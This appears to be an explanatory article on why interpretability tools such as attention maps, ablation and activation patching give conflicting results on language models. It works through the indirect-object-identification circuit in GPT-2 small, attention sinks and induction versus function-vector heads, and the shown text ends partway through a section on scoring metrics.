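# Why interpretability tools give noisy and conflicting results on large language models

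## What patching, ablation and attention maps measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps by which a neural network turns its input into its output, using the numbers inside the network as evidence. In much of the work on language models, researchers pick a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and try to find the internal parts that produce it. They can read attention maps, which show how heavily one part of the model draws on each earlier word. They can ablate a part, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing how the behaviour changes. They can also patch a part, which means copying its activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

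These tools often identify different parts of the same model as important. Even a single tool can give conflicting results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the settings of patching on several well-studied tasks and got different lists of important parts. Some of these conflicts come from errors, but others go away once it is clear what each tool measures, which depends on how the model is built.

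### How a transformer makes a prediction

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Many of the classic experiments use GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with about 0.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability software library TransformerLens, includes the sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...", with its last word missing. GPT-2 small receives this text as sixteen tokens, including one for the comma and one for each name together with the space before it.

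The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each consists of twelve attention heads followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show, unrolling all these additions gives a plain sum:

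final stream = token embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A component is a part of the model that an experimenter can measure or change separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a connection between two of them.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger its attention weight. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each of these positions, averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where the head gets information from, while the values and output matrix separately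 determine what it writes. MLP layers apply the same nonlinear transformation to each position on its own, so they don't move information between positions.

At the last position, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit can be split into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers.

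The model normalises the stream before each layer, and again before the unembedding, by subtracting the mean of the numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. That divisor depends on everything in the stream. For one fixed input it is a constant, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) omits it from the notation. But an experiment that changes one component also changes the divisor, which changes the size of every other component's contribution.

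### The sentence about John and Mary

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The task works well as a test because the right answer is a single token, there is one obvious wrong answer ("John", the subject), and a simple rule solves it: output the name that appears only once.

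Researchers usually score the task by logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". On the milk sentence, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. This makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John" (70% versus 4.5%). The subtraction also cancels irrelevant effects, such as that of a component that raises the logits of all names equally.

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the model, 79.7%, presumably because it counts a success only when the right name scores higher than every other token, not just "John".

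Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads to seven groups. The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", write information about the "John" just before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
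| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "and", and so supply the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
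| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when an experimenter removes the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for subject. The table makes the evidence look neater than it is. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because the attention of these heads is spread out. They also did not study the MLP layers, although removing every MLP layer after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task. Still, this behaviour is about as well studied as any in a language model, so it is a good example for seeing what the tools do.

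### Reading an attention map

An attention map is a grid of attention weights for one head and one prompt. Each row is a position that receives information, and each column is a position that supplies it. The row of interest for a name mover is the last one, for "to", where Wang and colleagues found an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. In the same row, the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 on the second "John".

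A weight of 0.59 means that 59% of the head's weighted average comes from that position. It doesn't show what the value vector there contains, what the output matrix does to it, or whether any later layer uses the result. For example, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" just as the name movers do, but they make "Mary" a less likely answer. Wang and colleagues needed a separate test to establish that name movers copy names. They passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's value and output matrices, then through the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

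### Ablating a head

An ablation changes the model's computation. The experimenter overwrites the output of one head, such as 9.9, while the model processes the sentence, then measures how far the logit difference falls.

An ablation can replace a head's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results. Later components may rely on the head's usual average output, so a zero can remove more than the information being studied. They instead used an average over sentences from the same template with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Charlie gave a book to". This average keeps the grammar and the presence of names but removes the information about which name occurs twice. An ablation therefore measures the loss from replacing a head's output with one particular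 alternative.

### Patching a head

Activation patching makes the alternative precise by using a second, matched prompt. In the version that Zhang and Nanda describe there are three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the experimenter saves the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". Now the right answer is "John".
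3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the component carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. To put this on a common scale, researchers divide the recovered part of the logit difference by the whole gap:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

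TransformerLens provides real values for a nearly identical pair of prompts about a bag and some shops. In the clean prompt, John gives the bag, and the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is +3.34. In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives it, and the difference is −3.20. If patching one head raised the corrupted run's difference to −1.24 (an invented number), the head would have recovered 1.96 of the 6.54 gap, a score of 0.30. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, though scores can fall outside that range.

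Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give quite different scores for the same head, because a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

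Noising is also a kind of ablation, in which the replacement activations come from a chosen prompt. The choice of prompt matters because patching can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts. For example, every IOI sentence calls for a name at the end. Components that only detect this do the same thing in both of the prompts above, so swapping their activations should change little, even if the model relies heavily on them.

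### Direct effect and total effect

Suppose someone asks how much head 9.9 contributes to the answer. There are at least two reasonable things to measure.

The direct effect is what the head writes straight to the output. An experimenter can calculate it from the clean run alone by multiplying the head's output vector by the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" and subtracting one result from the other. The total effect is the whole change in the logit difference when an experimenter alters the head and every later layer recomputes. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a single-layer model, the attention output affects the logits both directly and through the MLP layer that reads it. The direct effect includes only the first path, whereas ordinary ablation and patching measure the total effect.

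An early head such as 3.0 can matter even if it has almost no direct effect, because it affects the output through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace such routes. It changes what one chosen component receives from the head and leaves the head's other connections unchanged. When they used it to measure direct effects on the logits, they froze all the other attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute. Their "direct effect" therefore includes routes through later MLP layers, which the simple multiplication leaves out. As a result, two papers can report different quantities as the direct effect of head 9.9 on the same sentences.

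A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. The three name movers have the largest positive direct effects in the model, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up most of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found more generally that unembedding-based measures of direct effect and ablation-based measures of total effect were much less correlated than one would naively expect.

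### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually go beyond single heads and look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour, like the 26 heads in the table. To check a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. For IOI, the full model's mean logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit reaches 87% of the original. That is a good score, since Barez and colleagues put the typical figure for a circuit at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

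A high score does not guarantee that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random, but differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole effect, when a search selected the heads for the worst case. The 26 heads therefore leave out some of what GPT-2 small uses, which the 87% score does not measure.

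### Four complaints that people run together

Researchers who call interpretability results "noisy" or "unreliable" can mean at least four different problems, and fixing one does not help with the others.

Sometimes the result changes only because the sample of prompts changed. The TransformerLens demo uses eight IOI sentences, and their logit differences run from 1.72 to 5.77. The mean is 3.55, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues got from 100,000 sentences. The match is mostly luck, since a spread that wide would imply a standard error of about 0.5 if the eight were a random sample. Using more prompts reduces this noise, and resampling them puts an error bar on the result.

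Using more prompts makes a result more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the analyst's own choices. Zhang and Nanda patched every head in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 IOI sentences. They corrupted the second "John" either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to the token's vector. They scored both methods by the probability of the right answer and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Swapping names detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two main duplicate token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise detected none of the name movers, one of the duplicate token heads and two of the S-inhibition heads. It helps to run the reasonable alternatives and report all of them, or to fix one choice in advance and give the reason for it.

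Tools can also conflict because they measure different quantities. Head 9.9 has a large attention weight on "Mary" and a large direct effect, but its total effect can look small once the backup heads have compensated. All three measurements can be correct, so it would be a mistake to average them or go with the majority. The researcher has to decide which quantity the question is about, such as what the head writes or what the model loses without it, and compare only measurements of that quantity.

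The most worrying results are stable but wrong. Under random noise, Zhang and Nanda found that head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance on IOI, although earlier evidence indicates that it helps and the name swap showed no sign of harm. They tentatively suggest that the noise puts the model into a state unlike any a normal sentence produces, where the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears. If that is right, repeating the experiment on 500 new sentences would give the same wrong sign with a small error bar. Repetition cannot catch this kind of mistake, so it takes an independent check, such as a patch that keeps the model's internal states realistic, a prediction that could fail on new prompts, a test on a model whose mechanism is already known, or a serious attempt to fit a rival explanation to the same data.

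Barez and colleagues draw part of this distinction in their proposed standards for the field, where they score stability separately from causal validity, meaning whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. But they combine stability across random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrased prompts, so a low score would not show whether a study needs more data or a better-justified method.

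All the IOI results above come from GPT-2 small, which was already orders of magnitude smaller than state-of-the-art models when Wang and colleagues studied it in 2022. Most published tests of these tools use models of 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, and a few go up to 70 billion, but the largest models of 2026 are far larger still. Tests use smaller models partly because patching components one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each one, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as impractical for large models.

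## Why attention weights and causal tests disagree

An attention weight is one position's share of the average that a head computes. At position *i*, the head draws on every position *j* up to and including *i* and adds this to the residual stream:

head output at *i* = sum over *j* of (weight on *j*) × (value vector at *j* × output matrix)

An attention map shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so a token with a large weight can still contribute very little to the attention head's output.

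This example uses invented numbers. The prompt has two tokens, "Dear Mary", and an attention head operates at the second token. To keep the arithmetic simple, the residual stream has only two coordinates. The first coordinate adds directly to the logit difference, and the second has no direct effect on it.

| Token | Weight | Value after output matrix | Contribution | Length | Added to logit difference |
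|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 0.9 | (0.2, 0) | (0.18, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| "Mary" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

"Dear" receives nine tenths of the attention, yet "Mary" supplies 0.30 of the head's total direct effect of 0.48. If the vector for "Dear" were zero, its weight of 0.9 would contribute nothing. If an experimenter blocks the head from attending to "Dear", the softmax shifts all the weight to "Mary", and the direct effect rises from 0.48 to 3. The effect grows about sixfold because the weight on "Dear" was mostly reducing it.

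*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This accounts for the near-zero values, but it is only a partial fix. In the example, it makes "Mary" look almost three times as important as "Dear", although the contribution of "Mary" to the logit difference is less than twice as large. The length overstates the importance of "Mary" because much of its vector points in a direction that doesn't directly affect the answer.

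The word labels on an attention map's columns can also mislead, because a head in a later layer reads whatever the residual stream holds at that position by then. In the sentence about John and Mary, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up information that earlier heads wrote there about the first one.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about this concerned older models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and keep a state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of those states and passes it straight to the output layer. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction.

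Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which estimates how the prediction responds to a small change in the input, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (1 means the same ordering, 0 no relation) averaged 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDB figure rose to about 0.65, so some of the disagreement probably arises because the original encoder's state for each word already mixes in information from other words.

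The researchers then changed the attention weights and held everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found some close to the maximum possible difference. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. One exception was a model that identified diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling did change its positive predictions, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

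Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a model computes its attention using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that any single trained model would produce the substitute weights.

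Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of LSTM on six of the classification datasets. They first made the attention weights equal for every word. On AG News, the F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could hardly have mattered. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, which makes that task a fairer test of whether attention explains the model's predictions.

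They also trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDB, the copy scored 0.905 and the original 0.902, while their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. But the new weights were much less useful in a simple model that saw each word in isolation. That model scored 0.905 on IMDB with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copy's. The copy's weights also lowered scores on the diabetes and Stanford sentiment datasets, but not on the anaemia dataset.

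So the original weights do contain information about which words matter, and Jain and Wallace's title was too strong. Their main concern still stands, because in their reply Wiegreffe and Pinter also built a model with nearly the same predictions and very different attention. Neither paper's experiments used a transformer. In these LSTMs, one set of attention weights feeds directly into the output, which should be a favourable case for reading weights as explanations. GPT-2 small has 144 sets, and most affect the output largely through later layers.

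### Attention sinks

In most large language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, almost regardless of what it is. Xiao and colleagues called this an attention sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), they found it while trying to process long streams of text efficiently by keeping only recent tokens in memory. Prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were no longer in memory, and keeping just four of them restored performance.

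Attention sinks take up much of the attention map even in small models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports an average weight of 0.563 on the first position in GPT-2 small, across all heads in the fourth to eleventh of its twelve layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8, which was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

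Most of this weight seems to have very little effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has a very large hidden state but unusually small key and value vectors. Heads attend to it anyway because its key lies at a small angle to their queries. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. The marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head always has to attend to something, but it can limit its effect on the output by putting its weight on a token with a very small value vector.

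This is the "Dear Mary" example on a large scale, though it doesn't hold for every sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output. Deleting the first column of an attention map and rescaling the rest is also risky. If a head puts 0.97 on the first token, 0.02 on "Mary" and 0.01 elsewhere, rescaling gives "Mary" a weight of 0.67, which makes an almost inactive head look like a name mover.

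Researchers disagree about the cause. One candidate is massive activations, a handful of coordinates whose values can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these can lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

1. One or two early MLP layers write extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's residual stream.
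2. The values stay there through the middle layers, because each layer only adds to the stream.
3. Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, which shrinks all the other coordinates to almost nothing. The result is nearly the same vector on every prompt.
4. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and heads can learn queries that match it.

Massive activations can't fully explain attention sinks, although *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations at one particular layer, not from the softmax. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and 46.0% of the heads in their baseline had sinks. Changing the normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 but only reduced the share of heads with sinks to 42.0%. Adding a separate gate for each channel, which let the model scale attention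 outputs up or down depending on the current input, cut the share to 4.5% without hurting prediction quality. This is good evidence that sinks are mostly a makeshift way for the model to turn off a head's output.

The reason models need an off switch is less clear. Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated averaging would make the vectors at different positions too similar, and that sinks slow this down. In Gemma 7B, changing one word disturbed the other positions much more after they removed the start-of-text marker. They also found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token texts, and more as the training texts got longer. Sun and colleagues instead link sinks to short-range prediction, because the share fell to 1.2% when they trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since Barbero's group varied the maximum text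 length and Sun's group removed the early positions from the training objective.

GPT-2 small also has an attention sink at the first position, but it arises through a different mechanism. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced it to an interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP layer's processing of the position signal, and the key matrix. Replacing the first position's signal with the second's cut the average attention weight on the sink from 0.563 to 0.017, while erasing the identity of the first token left it at 0.561. Other architectures lack at least one of these components and still have sinks, so a correction that works for one model's attention maps may not work for another's.

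### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Sinks are easy to spot once a reader knows about them. A mismatch between attention weights and causal tests is harder to spot when a head does what its attention pattern suggests but the behaviour under study depends on something else.

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit for "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt), in large models as well as tiny ones. Later researchers proposed a rival mechanism, function-vector (FV) heads, which write a compact vector encoding the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding that vector to a run without useful examples can make the model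 perform the task.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares attention weights with a causal test in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To calculate an induction score from attention weights alone, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much weight each head put on the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. They calculated an FV score by patching. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten worked examples, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with unshuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

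The top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function vector (FV) score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads were in about the same range for FV score.

That correlation can make ablation results misleading. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads. An FV head at the 95th percentile for induction ranks about 51st. Removing the top 20 induction heads leaves it in place, but removing the top 100 takes it out too, and the damage then looks as if it came from losing induction. Yin and Steinhardt observed this when they replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs and tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction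 heads hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, and the damage approached that from removing FV heads as the number grew.

They then repeated the ablations, this time leaving the top 2% of the other kind of head intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still cut accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds had similar effects, so someone studying only small models could easily have attributed the accuracy to induction heads.

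The earlier work had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split. In all three models it tested, FV heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks with examples, but in two of them induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

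The evidence for FV heads is strong, but the comparison somewhat favored them over induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads by their causal effect on few-shot tasks and tested them on other few-shot tasks, but they selected induction heads by attention alone. They also protected only a small set of heads from ablation, so the FV heads they removed could still have fairly high induction scores. Copying may therefore contribute more than the ablation suggests, especially since many FV heads in the Pythia models were induction heads earlier in training.

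Attention patterns can miss some of the heads involved even in plain copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. The five heads identified as induction heads by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8% of this gain. Other heads in the same group provided redundant mechanisms for copying, although each had almost no effect when tested alone.

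### Choosing what to test

Attention maps are still useful because one run gives the weights of every head, with no need to patch them one at a time. Researchers can use a map to decide where to look and what to predict. Wang and colleagues, for example, got the idea for their copying test from the name movers' attention to "Mary". Researchers at Google DeepMind also used attention maps alongside patching on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

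If the hypothesis is about attention itself, the experimenter should also confirm that the intervention changed the attention. Otherwise, an unchanged output could just mean that the attention never moved. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) includes this check in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and OPT models, verifying that 16–24% of the attention has moved before testing whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

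The test also has to match the claim. A high induction score suggests that a head helps the model copy, and ablating the head on repeated random text tests that hypothesis. Whether the head helps the model learn a task from examples is a separate hypothesis, which needs its own ablation with correlated heads left intact.

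## How the replacement value, the prompt and the metric change the result

An ablation compares two runs of the same model:

effect = score with the component's normal output − score with a replacement output

The importance of head 9.9 is undefined until the experimenter chooses a replacement value, a prompt and a metric. Similarly, a goalkeeper's value to a football club depends on whether the alternative is an empty goal, an average goalkeeper or a particular rival.

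### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a component raises the logit of "Mary" by 3 on the usual sentence about John and Mary. On similar sentences with other names it still raises that logit by 2 on average, because part of what it does is boost names in general. On one sentence where the right answer is "John", it raises the logit of "Mary" by only 0.5. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any reaction in later layers.)

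Replacing the component's output with zero (zero ablation) lowers the score for "Mary" by 3. Replacing it with the average (mean ablation) lowers the score by 1, and replacing it with the output from the "John" sentence (resample ablation) lowers it by 2.5. All three results are correct. The first two differ because zero ablation removes everything the component writes, while mean ablation removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

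Mean ablation also needs a set of prompts to average over, so two studies that both report "mean ablation" can remove different information. Averaging over sentences that all end in a name preserves the information that a name comes next, whereas averaging over ordinary web text would remove most of it.

Gaussian noise and token swaps corrupt the prompt and not the component, and the experimenter then patches in clean activations.

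| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What does the model lose if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | What does it lose if the component writes the same thing on every prompt? |
| Resample ablation | What changes if the component carries another prompt's information? |
| Gaussian noise on a token's embedding, then patching | Which components bring the answer back after noise has garbled a word? |
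| Token swap, then patching | Which components carry the difference between two plausible words? |

The choice of replacement value can decide whether a connection belongs to a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this on tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a model's weights, so researchers know the mechanism in advance. One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling its value from another string changes nothing the model uses, so the circuit can leave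 it out.

Earlier researchers had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a similar one. Their answer key listed the connections that matter under zero ablation, but the methods used resampling or approximations to it, and none fully recovered the key. Miller and colleagues made a new key based on resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, which showed that the earlier failures had come from the mismatch between the methods and the answer key.

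### Choosing the other prompt

Patching adds a further choice, because its results depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent its language, and may leave the machinery for recalling facts untouched. Their guide lists similar options for the IOI task, including these:

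| Names in the clean prompt: John, Mary, John | What differs | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, **Mary** | Who gives the object | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| **Mary, John, Mary** | The two names trade places throughout | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary, **Alice** | No name repeats | Whether a name occurs twice |
| **Alice, Bob, Charlie** | Every name | All the components that process the names |

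Zhang and Nanda found that such a change can alter which heads are detected. They first changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored the results by logit difference. This detected seven heads, including three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They then kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones. This detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads. Three of these five heads (9.9, 10.7 and 11.10) had also been detected in the first experiment.

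These results fit what the heads do. In the first experiment, both names stay in place, but the one the model should pick changes. In the second, the names themselves change, so the experiment identifies the heads that copy them. Someone who ran only one of the experiments could easily publish half the circuit as the whole.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes while exploring, because these help identify what each component responds to. They recommend confirming a finished hypothesis with prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

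### Gaussian noise and token swaps

Gaussian noise became popular through work on factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that models retrieve such facts mainly in the early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower"). Their evidence came from adding noise to the subject's embeddings and then restoring clean MLP activations.

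Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, using 145 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, so each could serve as the corrupted version of the other. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. They patched a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. That peak nearly disappeared when they swapped tokens instead, whether they scored by probability or logit difference. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with token swaps.

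On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token swaps gave a sharper peak than noise, by a factor of up to 4. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate, and no fixed correction would convert one kind of result into the other.

On IOI, the disagreement between noise and swaps depends heavily on the score. The table shows which heads Zhang and Nanda detected when they corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, using the two-standard-deviation cut-off described earlier.

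| Score | Detected with both | Only with token swaps | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |

The two methods agree on only four out of nine heads when the metric is probability, but on seven out of eight when it is logit difference. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from the cut-off, since two heads with nearly equal effects look like a disagreement if one falls just inside it and the other just outside.

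With noise, the effect of head 0.10 had the wrong sign, which is a more serious problem. Using logit difference as the metric does not fully solve it, because the effect was still negative but too small to count as a detection.

Zhang and Nanda looked in the name movers for further signs that noise disrupts the model. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". A token swap keeps this pattern but reverses the roles of the names. With noise, the heads put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". This alone is weak evidence, since a model that lacked information about which name came twice would presumably split its attention even if everything else worked normally.

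Their next test is more convincing. They restored the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers. After a token swap, this recovered the entire logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). After noise was added instead, it recovered only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise had apparently damaged something beyond the information that the S-inhibition heads carry.

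Results on two other tasks were mixed. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 45. When heads were scored by logit difference over 300 prompts, token swaps detected five heads and noise detected eight, with three in common. In a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions, every combination of corruption and score detected the same two heads in the last layer. These heads usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had found that they move the answer to the end of the prompt.

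Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible and using noise only when a prompt has no suitable substitute word. That seems right, since the model could actually receive the swapped sentence as input, and the results show whether a component distinguishes between two real inputs.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The three scores in the table weigh the same change differently. Probability here means the probability of the right answer. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's whole output with its output in the clean run:

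KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p(clean) × log(p(clean) / p(patched))

It is 0 if the two outputs are identical, and any difference between them raises it above 0, even one unrelated to the task.

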